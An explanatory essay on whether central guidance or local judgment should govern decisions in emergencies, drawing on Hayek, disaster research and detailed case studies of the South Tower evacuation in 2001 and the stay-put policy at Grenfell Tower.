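# Central Guidance and Local Judgment in Emergencies: When Should an Automated System Overrule People on the Spot?

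## Who decides in an emergency, and what each side knows

People in emergencies often have a reason to disregard the instructions they are given. For example, a fire service tells everyone in a building to stay in their flats, and one resident opens her front door and finds smoke in the corridor. She could die whether she stays or leaves. The fire service knows how such buildings behave in a fire, and perhaps where this fire is, but it cannot see her corridor. She can see the smoke, but she knows nothing about the stairs six floors down.

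The instruction she received is central guidance, which one authority or system gives to many people or machines. Central guidance can be live, like a loudspeaker announcement, or written before the emergency, like the notice on the back of a hotel door. The notice is a standing instruction, which applies unless somebody withdraws it. Her decision at the door is local judgment, a decision made by the person or machine at the scene, based on what they can observe there.

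### Where, who, and how binding

Arguments about who should decide in an emergency tend to mix three questions: whether the decision is made centrally or on the spot, whether a human or a machine makes it, and whether people receive it as advice or as a binding order. Any combination of answers is possible, and "human against machine" is often a poor description of what is at stake.

An automated system can be either the local party or the central one. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance computer which, when another aircraft comes too close, issues a resolution advisory, a command to the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Here the computer is on the spot, and the human air traffic controller on the ground is the centre. When a county uses an automatic rule to send evacuation alerts to every telephone, the machine is at the centre and the humans are at the scene. The distinction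 is less clear for fleets of identical machines. Each machine decides from its own sensor readings, but if they all run the same program, a mistake in it affects the whole fleet, as a bad order from headquarters would.

Whether guidance is binding depends partly on the rules and partly on what people do. A pilot who is allowed to ignore a warning may still obey it by reflex. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, can turn advice into an order in practice. Likewise, an order that nobody can enforce is little more than advice. An override occurs when a person or machine sets aside another's decision. Because a pilot who overrides a computer is in a very different position from one who is overridden by it, any mention of an override needs to specify who overrode whom.

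### Knowledge of time and place

The classic argument for the person on the spot comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was arguing against central economic planning and did not discuss fires or floods. He argued that the facts a planner would need exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory fragments held by separate people. The choice between central and local planning therefore depends on whether it is easier to bring all those fragments to one authority or to give each individual the extra information he needs to fit his plans in with everybody else's.

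Hayek thought the answer depended on the kind of knowledge. He conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. But they lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples included a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers and a person who knows of an idle machine. Headquarters can't get this knowledge from statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those small differences. Local knowledge also matters most when things change, since a central plan would be enough if events went as expected.

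This applies well to the resident at her door. "Smoke in the corridor on the ninth floor, thin, coming from the left" is knowledge of time and place, and it may be out of date in two minutes. She has an information advantage, meaning that she knows something the other side does not and, importantly, knows it in time to act on it. She could telephone, describe the smoke and wait for a decision. This is escalation, which means passing a decision from the scene to a central person or system and waiting for the answer. It gives the centre her knowledge but takes minutes, and it takes longer when two hundred other people are telephoning too.

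Hayek wrote that the "man on the spot" cannot decide solely on the basis of his intimate but limited knowledge of his surroundings, and that decentralisation therefore solves only part of the problem. People who quote him sometimes leave this out. In a market, prices supply the missing information. When tin becomes scarce, its users need not know why, because a higher price is enough to make them use less. Emergencies have no equivalent signal. A resident on the ninth floor cannot see how crowded the stairs are, or that the exit she has in mind is blocked. Unless something else supplies that information, Hayek's argument supports local judgment only where the local facts are sufficient by themselves.

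### What the centre can see and do

The centre has information advantages of its own. Leonard and Howitt (2010) describe two in *Organizing Response to Extreme Emergencies*, a paper that grew out of their testimony to the inquiry into the Australian bushfires that killed 173 people in February 2009. A few people at the centre can provide many sites with expertise that is slow and expensive to build. The centre also has a better view of the whole response, so it can notice when parts of it are working against each other.

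Someone overlooking the scene can sometimes literally see more than the crews on the spot. In 1998 a high-speed train struck a bridge at Eschede in Germany and brought it down, and 101 people died. *A Critical Examination of the Assumptions Regarding Centralized Coordination* (Groenendaal, Helsloot and Scholtens, 2013) recounts that an emergency manager on a hill saw two separate areas of wreckage. Every arriving crew drove to the first one it came to, unaware of the other, which was reasonable given what they could see. Communications were down, so the incident commander had a fire engine block the main road, which forced later crews onto a different road that led to the second site.

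Apart from any advantage in knowledge, the centre can produce a coordination gain, a benefit that comes only when people's actions fit together. In an invented example, a staircase lets out 50 people a minute and 1,000 people are in the building. Of these, 200 are close to the fire and have five minutes to get out; the other 800 have twenty-five. If the 200 go first, they are out in four minutes and everyone is out in twenty. If all 1,000 head for the stairs at once and leave in random order, 250 get out in the first five minutes, but on average only 50 of them are from the group in danger. The other 150 in that group are still inside when their time runs out. Everyone was right to leave, but nobody could work out a safe order of departure from what they could see in their own corridor.

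### One mistake for everyone

These advantages have to be weighed against common error, a mistake in central guidance that harms everyone who follows it at once. Suppose a thousand people must each choose whether to stay or leave. The same choice is right for all of them and, for simplicity, nobody's choice affects anybody else. Central guidance is right 90% of the time. Local judgment is right 80% of the time, and people judge independently of one another.

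If everyone follows the guidance, an average of 100 people do the wrong thing, but the actual number is never 100. Nine times in ten nobody is wrong, and one time in ten all 1,000 are. If everyone uses local judgment instead, the average doubles to 200, but the actual number is usually close to it. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 13, so the number of people who go wrong will nearly always fall between 160 and 240.

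Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths should prefer the guidance here, even though everyone who follows it may make the same error. The spread of outcomes still matters, because a district's hospitals and rescue crews may cope with 200 people in trouble and fail completely with 1,000. A common error in a standing instruction is also repeated in other buildings that display the same notice. But a common error is easier to correct than 200 separate misjudgments, because one announcement can correct it for everybody, provided that somebody at the centre finds out in time.

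Assuming that people err independently makes local judgment look safer than it is, because people in one building smell the same smoke and watch what their neighbours do. If the correlation between any two people's errors is only 0.1, the average number of people who err stays at 200, but the standard deviation rises from 13 to about 127. A crowd that copies its first few members can make a common error even without central guidance.

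The authority can also take a middle course by issuing guidance and letting people override it when they have strong evidence against it. A formula can express how strong that evidence must be, and whether people have a duty to obey in the meantime is an ethical question.

### Command, coordination and a mark on the door

Disaster researchers have argued over a version of this problem for decades, mostly with professional responders in mind rather than the public. The command-and-control model took shape in the United States after the Second World War, when planners borrowed military doctrine for civil defence. Frontline units report to commanders, who collect the information, decide what to do and give the units orders. The modern Incident Command System, a standard hierarchy that American agencies adopt during an emergency, developed from this model.

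Sociologists who studied disasters in the field came to doubt the command model. Dynes (1994), in *Community Emergency Planning*, traced it to the assumption that emergencies resemble an enemy attack and produce social chaos that only command can cure. He held that people's actual behaviour in emergencies does not fit this assumption. He and his colleague Enrico Quarantelli favoured a coordination model, in which existing organisations keep their own authority and work together through joint planning, rehearsals, personal contacts and shared operations centres. Quarantelli objected that officials at higher levels need time to understand what is happening, which they do not have in the first hours of a disaster.

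Moynihan notes in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* that the US federal government made incident command its preferred approach because it had succeeded in emergencies such as forest fires, but that it then seemingly failed in the response to Katrina. Elsewhere, quoted by Groenendaal and colleagues, he concluded that "the incident commander is not truly a commander", because obedience depends on whether the other members of the network accept the commander's position and the particular task.

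Groenendaal and colleagues argue that both models wrongly assume that someone above the front line must coordinate the tasks of frontline units, and that commanders can do so in the first hours. After a rail accident at Ais Gill in England in 1995, the first commanders on the scene discussed three ways of getting casualties to hospital and chose one, but the responders pursued all three. One explanation comes from research on experienced fire commanders, who mostly do not compare options under time pressure. They recognise a familiar type of situation and do what worked before, so they hardly need an order that fits their habits and may not act on one that conflicts with them. During a wildfire near Storm King Mountain in Colorado in 1994, firefighters retreating uphill died still holding their tools, although others on the ridge had shouted at them to drop the tools and hurry.

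Their alternative is to let coordination emerge from a few simple rules. After a fireworks explosion in the Netherlands destroyed more than a thousand homes, rescuers agreed to put a coloured sign on the door of each building they had searched. A team that saw a sign moved on to the next door. The teams didn't need a supervisor, a working radio or a map of the whole search. Much like the price of tin in Hayek's example, the sign condensed what others knew into a signal that a person could act on locally. People can therefore sometimes improvise the missing half of Hayek's solution.

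Groenendaal and colleagues describe how crews who rely on local cues can attack a fire from opposite sides of a building without knowing of each other, so that one crew drives the flames towards the other. They report that this happened at a fatal fire in the Dutch village of De Punt in 2008. For such dangers they keep a binding central instruction that everyone must withdraw at once when a whistle signal sounds. They want the signal used rarely so that it stays effective.

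The evidence for their larger claim is also fairly weak. It relies on accounts by commanders in the Amsterdam fire service, where one of the three worked. These commanders could not recall first-hand cases in which their lack of control had caused trouble, but they may not be well placed to notice such cases if they cannot see the front line. Better support comes from Swedish exercises in which Johan Berlin and Eric Carlström watched police, fire and ambulance crews work side by side with little collaboration. They found no sign that more collaboration would have helped, because the crews' tasks barely depended on one another. If that is typical, trained services at a single site gain little from coordination. The exercises provide little evidence about whether coordination would help a thousand residents who share one staircase.

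The most serious counter-argument, published before the simple-rules proposal, concerns scarce resources. Leonard and Howitt expect a central team in an extreme event to be overwhelmed by problems too varied for it to handle, so they want trained local units to act at their own discretion. But they leave the centre three jobs: setting goals and priorities, coordinating units when their work intersects, and allocating what is in short supply. A team can use a mark on a door to decide which house to search next, but no such mark can settle which of two burning towns should get the only available aircraft. People in each town, judging by what they see, will say theirs should.

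Relief after the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria shows how a single operation can need both central guidance and local judgment. More than 300,000 tents went up in "tent cities" in the hard-hit Turkish provinces, but some stood empty while the number of people without shelter grew. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Planning Matters*, many people would not move because they could not leave their livestock and land, which villagers could have told the planners. *Planning Matters* also argues that large disasters need central coordination to allocate scarce resources. The two points are compatible because the centre can decide how many tents each province gets and leave people on the spot to judge where farmers will agree to sleep.

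In a crisis, authority tends to move upward, away from the people with local knowledge. Boin, 't Hart and colleagues (2016) note in *Decision Making and Coordinating* that many studies find this shift, with responsibility passing to regional, national or even international bodies as the scale grows. This makes sense for allocating aircraft, but passing up decisions that depend on the state of one street adds to the centre's load when, on Leonard and Howitt's account, the centre is closest to being overwhelmed.

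### Firms in the 2008 crisis

Measured comparisons of central and local decision-making in disasters are hard to find, and the best numbers come from business. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) examines whether manufacturers that had delegated power to their plant managers before the 2008 financial crisis came through it better than those run from headquarters. The paper places the question in the old debate between Hayek and Oskar Lange. Lange argued in 1936 that a central planner could coordinate better, for instance by accounting for the costs that one person's choices impose on others.

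Their model gives each side one advantage. The plant manager knows more, but may want something other than profit. Headquarters can correct him only if it can tell from early results what he has done. The net gain from centralising is

P(u) × (1 − α) × k − C

where P(u) is the chance that headquarters can read the manager's choice from the results, α is the chance that his preferred choice is also the profitable one, k is the loss when it isn't, and C is the cost of monitoring him. A crisis pushes in both directions. It may raise k, because managers resist painful cuts, and this favours headquarters. It also raises the turbulence u, which makes results harder to read and lowers P. With made-up values of α = 0.6, k = 100 and C = 10, centralising gains 30 when P is 1 and loses 2 when P falls to 0.2. Theory alone cannot say which effect wins.

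To find out, the researchers used telephone interviews from 2006 with plant managers at medium-sized firms in ten OECD countries. Interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without permission, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers did not know how the firms had performed. Sales data were available for 1,330 firms. A second sample, from a US Census Bureau survey, covered about 8,800 American plants. The researchers' main measure of how hard the crisis struck was the fall in exports.

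In the industries that suffered a fall, sales shrank by about 11.8% a year at the more centralised firms and 8.2% at the more decentralised ones. There was almost no difference in industries that escaped the fall. The American plants showed a similar gap of 3.5 percentage points. The gap opened in 2008 and closed after roughly five years. Decentralised firms did relatively better where turbulence, measured by how fast plants added and dropped products, had risen most. This is what one would expect if local information becomes more valuable when conditions change quickly. Aghion and colleagues say that decentralisation will still be the wrong choice in many environments.

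The study is weak evidence about disasters, and not only because it is observational and confined to manufacturing. The plant managers were experienced, held their authority before the crisis, and had months to notice and reverse a mistake, whereas the resident with smoke in her corridor may never have been in a fire before. Plants in different towns also don't have to share a staircase as residents do, so the study provides little evidence about the gain from coordination, which is the best argument for central control in an evacuation. Finally, the model justifies central control by assuming that managers may pursue their own interests against those of headquarters, but a fire service and a resident normally both want her to get out alive.

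## The World Trade Center's South Tower, 2001

At 8:46 on the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers flew an airliner into the North Tower of the World Trade Center in New York. The South Tower, a nearly identical 110-storey office building beside it, was undamaged and had about 8,500 people inside. Within the next sixteen minutes, they heard over the loudspeakers that their building was safe and that they should return to their offices. At 9:03 a second hijacked airliner hit the South Tower, roughly between the 78th and 84th floors, and the tower collapsed 56 minutes later.

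People on the upper floors who ignored the announcement and went downstairs were more likely to survive. That doesn't mean the advice was unreasonable, or that the people who ignored it knew of the coming danger.

### What people saw and what they heard

The fullest account of the evacuation is *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, by Averill, Mileti and colleagues, part of the investigation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most South Tower survivors had heard, seen or felt the first crash. People at windows facing north or west could see that the damage was severe. Brian Clark, who worked on the 84th floor, remembered flames swirling outside a window two yards from him, according to American RadioWorks' *The Response on the Ground*. Other people knew much less. One survivor from above the 100th floor heard from a colleague that there was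 a fire in the North Tower, and packed a bag, expecting to go to the gym and come back.

Announcements came from a command station in the South Tower's lobby, where a deputy fire safety director was on duty. He died in the collapse, so what he knew is uncertain. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks, found that his counterpart in the North Tower did not learn for about ten minutes that a commercial jet had hit the building. Fire chiefs in the North Tower's lobby did not know which floors the plane had struck or what the fire looked like from outside. Somebody at a window on the South Tower's 84th floor therefore knew more about the fire next door than the staff in the lobby below, but had no more warning of a second aircraft.

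Several people in authority were giving advice at once, and they disagreed.

| Time | Message | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:49 | Port Authority police: everybody should leave the South Tower | One caller from the bank Morgan Stanley |
| About 8:49 or 9:00 | Loudspeakers: the South Tower is safe, return to your offices | The whole building |
| 8:53 | Port Authority police: bring everybody down | One caller on the 95th floor |
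| By 8:57 | Fire chiefs: evacuate the South Tower | Building staff and a police officer; perhaps not the announcer |
| 9:00 | Port Authority police commander: evacuate the whole complex | Officers on a radio channel the announcer could not hear |
| 9:02 | Loudspeakers: you may leave if conditions on your floor warrant it | The whole building |

The Commission puts the first announcement at about 8:49, whereas Averill and colleagues put it at 9:00. One survivor from a floor in the 60s recalled that she heard an announcement, returned to her desk, and telephoned her mother and her spouse. Two colleagues then came to tell her that people were jumping from the North Tower, and she gathered her things again. All this could have happened in the three minutes between 9:00 and the plane hitting the South Tower, but it fits more easily into a longer period. The two times would be consistent if the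 announcement was made more than once.

Survivors also disagreed about whether the announcement was reassurance that they could go back or an instruction to do so. Clark remembered hearing that people on their way out "may" use the lifts to return. But their training may have made even this mild wording sound like an order. According to *Heroism and Horror*, the Commission's chapter on the emergency response, most people recalled being taught in fire drills simply to wait for instructions. During the drills, they gathered beside an intercom in the middle of the floor and never went into the stairwells.

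### The case for keeping people inside

Leaving was dangerous too. Wreckage and people were falling onto the plaza between the towers, and debris and jet fuel killed 18 people outside that morning. Thousands of people from the North Tower also needed the exits. Averill and colleagues report that building security sent a lift full of South Tower workers back up from the lobby, presumably so they wouldn't get in the way of that evacuation. If so, the guards sought a coordination gain by letting people in the burning building leave first.

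Experience also supported keeping most people in place. After terrorists bombed the complex in 1993, the evacuation took more than four hours, and many of the injuries happened during the evacuation. The standard practice for an ordinary high-rise fire was to move only the people on and next to the burning floors. Computer simulations for NIST suggest that this takes 4 to 11 minutes in such a tower, while emptying an undamaged tower of 8,800 people takes at least 52 to 71 minutes.

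Crowding was less of a problem than it might have been because the tower was less than half full. NIST estimated that if each tower had held 19,800 people that morning, about 14,000 would have been unable to get out. If the tower had been fuller, people on the upper floors might have been stuck behind thousands who were in no immediate danger.

The argument about debris was weaker after the first ten minutes or so, because by then officials were sending evacuees through the underground shopping concourse, which protected them from debris falling on the plaza. Partly for this reason, the Commission was harsher about the order to people in the lobby to go back upstairs than about the advice to stay, which it called "understandable". Guards could have kept the people in the lobby where they were or sent them out through the concourse.

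Without the second aircraft, the advice would probably have caused no deaths. The fire chiefs had already asked for an evacuation, and the Commission presumes it would have gone ahead. If everybody had started down at 9:02, they would have been out by about 10:13 according to the slower simulation, before the North Tower fell at 10:28.

The people who left early mostly didn't foresee a second plane either, but they had good reasons to be cautious, and their caution saved them from it. When NIST's interviewers asked survivors for their main reason for leaving, 26% named what they had seen of the North Tower, 21% said somebody had told them to go, and 17% said they had been afraid or felt in danger. Another 6% remembered 1993 and thought of a bomb.

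### What the survivors can and cannot tell us

NIST's telephone survey is unusually good for disaster research. Interviewers drew names at random from the lists of people with passes to each tower, and spoke to 440 survivors from the North Tower and 363 from the South. Percentages for either tower have a margin of error of at most five points. The researchers also held about 225 long interviews in person, seeking out floor wardens, people who had been near the impact floors, and relatives who had spoken by telephone to somebody inside.

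Between 86% and 91% of South Tower survivors had started to leave before the second plane hit (answers to two questions differed slightly). An estimated 41% of survivors, or about 3,200 people, were already out of the building. About three-quarters of the occupants who had been above the 78th floor got below the impact zone in time.

For the South Tower, Averill and colleagues counted 630 dead occupants, of whom 619 were at or above the impact floors and 11 were below them. They could identify only 18 people who were at or above those floors when the plane struck and still escaped. Survival therefore depended on being below the 78th floor by 9:03. People on the 40th floor who obeyed the announcement lost some time but nearly always lived.

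This makes the effect of the announcement very hard to measure. A survey of survivors includes people who obeyed it on the lower floors but almost no one who obeyed it on the upper floors. Many interviewees did name the announcement as an obstacle to their evacuation, and the Commission writes that "many" people stayed on their floors because of it while others went back up. The Commission gives a number for only one group, the 20 people whom security officials in the ground-floor lobby sent upstairs. Neither the interviews nor the Commission's account provides a reliable total for those who stayed or turned back.

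Records of the dead don't fill the gap, because NIST's researchers usually had to infer a victim's location from their employer and office floor. They often could not tell whether that person had never left, or had left and returned. Some people also went back for reasons of their own. One survivor had gone down a few floors from an office in the 50s, remembered being the floor's fire warden, and took a lift back up to check for colleagues.

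The announcement cannot have caused more than about 630 deaths among the occupants, and the true number must be lower, since some of the victims would have been on those floors anyway. How much lower depends heavily on the disputed time of the announcement. In the North Tower, where damage had put the lifts out of action, the median survivor covered 1.2 floors a minute on the stairs. At that pace, a person who heard the announcement at 9:00 and ignored it would have descended about four floors before the impact. If the announcement came at 8:49, the same person would have descended about 17 floors, enough to get from the 90th floor to below the impact zone.

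Such a calculation probably understates how far people could have got, because the South Tower's lifts were still working. It also matters less for the hundreds of people on the 78th floor who were waiting for express lifts or deciding whether to go back to work. Many of them died when the plane hit, and even three minutes on the stairs might have saved them.

A comparison with the North Tower doesn't settle the matter either. The loudspeakers there had failed, so survivors heard no announcement, and half of them had left their floors within about five minutes. The figures for the South Tower are similar. But people in the North Tower had felt their building shake and seen ceilings fall, so they had far stronger reasons to leave. Averill and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two towers.

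### Companies that decided for themselves

Employers made some of the most effective decisions. Morgan Stanley occupied more than 20 floors of the South Tower, and its security officials decided to evacuate the staff. Rick Rescorla, the bank's head of security there, who died in the tower, had made employees practise going down the stairs in the years after the 1993 bombing.

Rescorla went against the building's announcement, and stories about him often present this as defiance of authority. But his colleagues were leaving by a route they had rehearsed, on the instruction of somebody whose job was to give it, rather than each deciding for themselves. Morgan Stanley's decision was local judgment from the building management's point of view, but a trader on the 60th floor received it as central guidance.

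A Morgan Stanley employee also telephoned the Port Authority police for advice at 8:49, and they said everybody should get out. It isn't clear whether this advice reached the people who decided to evacuate the bank's staff, but at least some officials agreed with them from the start.

Smaller employers also told staff to leave. A manager on a floor in the 90s told everyone without special responsibilities to go, and company management on a floor in the 30s told staff to go without waiting for the building's managers.

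An employer is well placed to make this kind of decision. Its managers can look out of the window, they know who is on the floor, and they can keep people together on the way down. If they evacuate unnecessarily, the company may lose a morning's work. But they can't see the whole staircase. Had the tower been full, 20 floors leaving from the middle of the building could have blocked the way for people higher up, and Morgan Stanley's security staff could not have worked out who should go first.

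### Was the advice unreasonable, or just slow to change?

An instruction is reasonable if it is a good choice given what its author knows or could find out in time, and correct if following it turns out better than the alternative. The advice to return was clearly incorrect for people on the upper floors, but it is harder to judge whether it was reasonable.

The first announcement told people that the incident was in the other building and that they should stay in or return to their offices. The Commission points out that the statement about the incident was consistent with written procedure, but the instruction matched no known procedure or order. At 8:49 the deputy fire safety director had said that he would wait for "the boss from the Fire Department or somebody" before ordering an evacuation, so he thought he needed permission to send people out. If he made the announcement, he apparently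 did not think he needed permission to send them back. A more cautious announcement would have described the incident, said that the South Tower was undamaged, and told people who wished to leave to use the concourse.

There was good reason to let people leave the South Tower even without the threat of a second plane. Suppose, for illustration, that a hurried evacuation would kill one person and that a disaster in the tower would kill 600 of those who stayed. Evacuation is then the better choice if the chance of such a disaster is greater than 1 in 600. The chance is presumably much smaller for an ordinary fire in a neighbouring building, so it would be a mistake to evacuate for every such fire. But a jet had just destroyed several floors of the North Tower, and nobody in charge understood how badly it had damaged the complex. By 8:57 the fire chiefs had judged the whole site unsafe, without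 considering the possibility of another attack.

Whether the advice was defensible therefore depends partly on the time. At 8:49, the person giving it had very little information, and telling people to stay was a defensible guess, although he did not need to tell them to go back. By 9:00, better-informed people had concluded that people should leave, and the advice was defensible only if nobody had told him.

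The charge that the guidance could not be corrected in time is stronger. In Fire Engineering's *First Chief on the Scene*, a chief recalls joining others in telling "the fire safety director" to evacuate the South Tower. Nobody knows whether that order reached the man at the South Tower's microphone. The correction announced at 9:02 was also poor, because it left the decision to local judgment but directed people's attention to the wrong facts. It said that people could leave "if conditions on your floor warrant". Most floors were in perfect condition, so anyone there who applied that test literally would have stayed.

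Emergency telephone operators kept giving the old advice for much longer. Their procedure for high-rise fires was to tell callers to stay where they were and wait for rescue, much like the "stay put" advice at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017. The fire chiefs had abandoned it for both towers by 8:57, but nobody told the operators, and many repeated it for the next hour. After the second impact, one damaged staircase in the South Tower was still passable, at least at first, but the operators did not know this. At least a hundred people were alive on the 88th and 89th floors, and some of them phoned to ask what to do. The Commission thinks the operators' advice may have kept some callers from trying to go down.

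## Grenfell Tower and the instruction to stay put, 2017

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in North Kensington, west London. In the early hours of 14 June 2017 a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread to the outside of the building and killed 71 people, including a baby who was stillborn after his mother had escaped. The first emergency call came at 00:54. Until 02:47 the London Fire Brigade's policy was for residents to stay in their flats unless fire, heat or smoke reached them.

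"Stay put" was a standing instruction and, unlike the loudspeaker announcements of 2001, it had an engineering reason. That reason had stopped applying to Grenfell long before anyone withdrew the advice. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019), for which the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick held 88 days of hearings, gives the fullest account of how this happened.

### Why people in tower blocks stay put

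The walls, floors and front door of each flat in a high-rise block should contain a fire long enough for a crew to arrive and put it out. Engineers call this compartmentation. If it works, a fire on the fourth floor poses little danger to somebody on the fifteenth. She would take a greater risk by opening her door onto a smoky lobby and walking down past the burning floor. When residents stay put, they also leave the stairs free for firefighters and for the few people who do need to get out. Building regulations did not require a block like Grenfell to have an alarm or loudspeakers that could reach every flat.

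Firefighters' experience supported the stay-put policy. Andrew Walton, a station manager who commanded briefly at Grenfell, told the inquiry that in high-rise fires crews only ever evacuated the flat on fire and those around it. Such experience is good evidence for staying put in buildings whose compartments contain a fire, but almost no help in judging what to do when they don't. Because the policy seldom failed, few officers had any practice in withdrawing it.

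### How the cladding removed the premise

At first the Grenfell fire looked like one that the policy would handle well. The first engines arrived within five minutes of the call, but the fire had already spread beyond the kitchen by the time a crew put out the burning fridge-freezer there.

A recent refurbishment had covered the concrete building with foam insulation boards and, over them, aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. Both the foam and the polyethylene burn. The inquiry found that the fire had entered this outer layer by 01:09, reached the fifth floor by 01:13 and reached the top of the tower by 01:26. It then spread sideways in both directions, and by 02:45 it was burning on all four sides.

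The flames climbed the outside of the building and came in through the windows, so the concrete floors could not stop them from spreading. By 01:30 the fire involved some 20 flats on the east side. Compartments that should have failed one at a time, if at all, were failing together. The advice to stay put had suited nearly everyone at 01:10, but an hour later the same advice was wrong for nearly everyone.

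### Who got out, and when

When the fire started, 297 people were in the tower. The inquiry relied mainly on security camera footage to work out when people left. Some of the figures below were calculated by subtraction from the inquiry's totals.

| Time | People who left | Still inside at the end | State of the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:54–01:15 | 28 | 269 | Clear |
| 01:15–01:30 | 84 | 185 | Some smoke at some levels, passable |
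| 01:30–01:50 | 56 | 129 | Worsening from about 01:35, largely clear until about 01:50 |
| 01:50–02:07 | 0 | 129 | Smoke increasing |
| After 02:07 | 59 | 70 | Smoky and in places hot, but never completely impassable |

Many of the 168 people who left by 01:50 were unwilling to stay in a burning building. They did not obstruct each other or the firefighters. According to Barbara Lane, a fire safety engineer who advised the inquiry, the stairs could have taken everybody at once. The need to keep the stairs clear was therefore a weak reason for holding people back at Grenfell, though it was a serious one in a tower with thousands of occupants.

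Leaving was much more dangerous after 01:50. To reach the stairs, residents had to cross the lobby on their own floor, and *Dr Barbara Lane report* notes that conditions in the lobbies seem to have become much worse between 01:40 and 02:40. At about 02:20 a crew brought down a woman they had found between the 20th and 21st floors. She was alert at first, but the stairs grew hotter on the way down and she lost consciousness. Firefighters revived her at the bottom. Even so, Lane records that residents were still escaping by themselves as late as 04:20.

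Of the 129 people inside at 01:50, 59 (46%) survived. This percentage doesn't measure the chance of survival for someone who started down the stairs at that moment. Firefighters helped some of the 59, and the last came out after eight in the morning. The 70 who died probably included both people who stayed and people who tried to leave, and the totals don't separate them.

Staying and leaving both became more dangerous during the night, but leaving could still be fairly safe when the danger of staying was already rising. At 01:30 a resident on the far side of the tower might have had clean air in her flat and a fairly clear staircase. Leaving would have lost her only a night's sleep if the fire never reached her flat, but if she stayed and it did, the stairs would no longer be clear when she needed them. The longer residents followed the advice to wait, the less time they had to get out safely.

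The inquiry concluded that the brigade should have ordered an evacuation between 01:30 and 01:50. By then it was or should have been obvious that rescuing callers flat by flat was not working and that the stairs would not stay passable for long. The order came about an hour after 01:50. Lane thought the policy had failed earlier than the inquiry did, according to Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave*. She accepted that withdrawing it was not an easy decision, but was particularly concerned that the brigade took another 41 minutes to do so after declaring a major incident at 02:06.

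A rough calculation suggests how much difference the delay made. In the 15 minutes before 01:30, 84 people left despite the policy of staying put. At that pace, another 112 would have been out by 01:50, instead of 56, and the tower would have been empty soon after 02:00. The pace would tend to slow because people who can leave easily usually go first, but the stairs had room for more people, and an order to leave would presumably have sent more of them down.

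### What each group knew

Like Hayek's planner, the incident commander needed facts that were scattered among different people. Until 01:50 the commander was Michael Dowden, a watch manager who had arrived with the first engine. He stood near the south-east corner of the tower, where he could see the fire climbing but not what was happening inside.

Residents knew whether there was smoke in their own flats and lobbies, and many told the emergency operators. The inquiry counted 37 calls from inside the tower by 01:50. In about 20 of them, from flats on floors 3 to 23, the callers said they were trapped or the operator had to stay on the line. An earlier fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, had led to four calls of this kind.

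Some of this information was lost at each step on its way to Dowden. The control room passed on messages about ten flats to the command unit, a vehicle parked near the tower. Dowden learned that there were "multiple" calls, but never how many or where they came from. He had put another officer in charge of the calls, which added another step, and he did not ask the control room himself. With those details, he would have seen from the rising number of calls that conditions were getting worse, and from their locations that no side of the building was safe.

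Crews inside the tower had found smoke in lobbies as high as the 20th floor. They reported to the bridgehead, the brigade's forward base on one of the lower floors. Dowden did not ask the bridgehead for their reports either.

Communication was no better under Andrew O'Loughlin, a deputy assistant commissioner who took command at about 01:56. He assumed that flats in the south-west corner were still a refuge, although seven calls had come from that corner before 02:00. At 02:09 a police helicopter crew reported people leaning out of windows on the top six floors of the west and south-west sides. The helicopter's video link was not working, and the inquiry found no evidence that O'Loughlin tried to reach the crew another way. He was surprised to hear at 02:41 that 58 adults and 16 children were trapped.

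By then many firefighters were working hard to pass on messages. The inquiry describes an officer copying details from about 30 pieces of paper onto a whiteboard. Runners took forms from there to a watch manager, who worked first on the bonnet of a car, then on the ground under a covered walkway, and later on boards laid across some bins. At the bridgehead, another officer wrote flat numbers on the lobby wall. One runner said that nobody ever asked him to report back on how the searches had gone.

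All this served to match crews to flats. Each call was treated as a separate rescue, and for a long time nobody considered the calls together to ask whether the advice was still right. At about 02:35 two senior officers did: Joanne Smith, who managed the control room, and Adrian Fenton, a deputy assistant commissioner. They decided that operators should tell every caller to leave, whatever the circumstances. They couldn't see the tower and had no reports from the bridgehead, but they concluded from the calls alone that nowhere in the building was safe.

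The operators, who were nowhere near the fire, therefore had better information than Dowden. He could see the flames clearly, but conditions inside the flats mattered more, and the operators had been hearing about those for an hour. They had difficulty using what they knew, because calls had overwhelmed them by 01:30 and each operator was dealing with one frightened person at a time. Somebody whose only job was to count the calls and plot them on a diagram of the building might have seen the pattern much sooner.

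### "An article of faith"

Dowden had the authority to change the advice. Government guidance warned that "stay put" might become untenable if a fire spread unexpectedly, and a brigade policy allowed commanders to tell the control room to abandon it. But neither Dowden nor the officers who followed him had been trained to recognise when this was necessary. The inquiry regarded this lack of training, rather than incompetence, as the main reason he did not order an evacuation.

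Dowden was also too junior for the job and had little help. Under the brigade's rules, an assistant commissioner, several ranks above him, should command a fire that needs 16 engines. He had asked for 25 by 01:32, and later said he had "felt helpless" a few minutes before that. Two station managers arrived in the next few minutes, but neither took over or raised the question of evacuation.

Fire commanders under time pressure tend to act on the familiar situation they recognise, which here was a kitchen fire in a concrete tower. Several officers continued to see the fire that way. Richard Welch, a group manager, thought the calls came from people panicking about smoke from open windows. He said he had no reason to believe that compartments were failing because "it's not something that we see". Welch also believed for a time that he was the incident commander, although O'Loughlin already was.

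Walton's reasoning shows how hard it was to abandon the policy from within. He held that a building cannot be evacuated once its design has failed so badly that no means of escape remain. On that view, there is never a time to order an evacuation, because it is unnecessary while the compartments hold and impossible once they fail. This wrongly assumes that compartments and stairs fail together. At Grenfell, the stairs stayed largely clear for at least 20 minutes after the fire began to enter flats.

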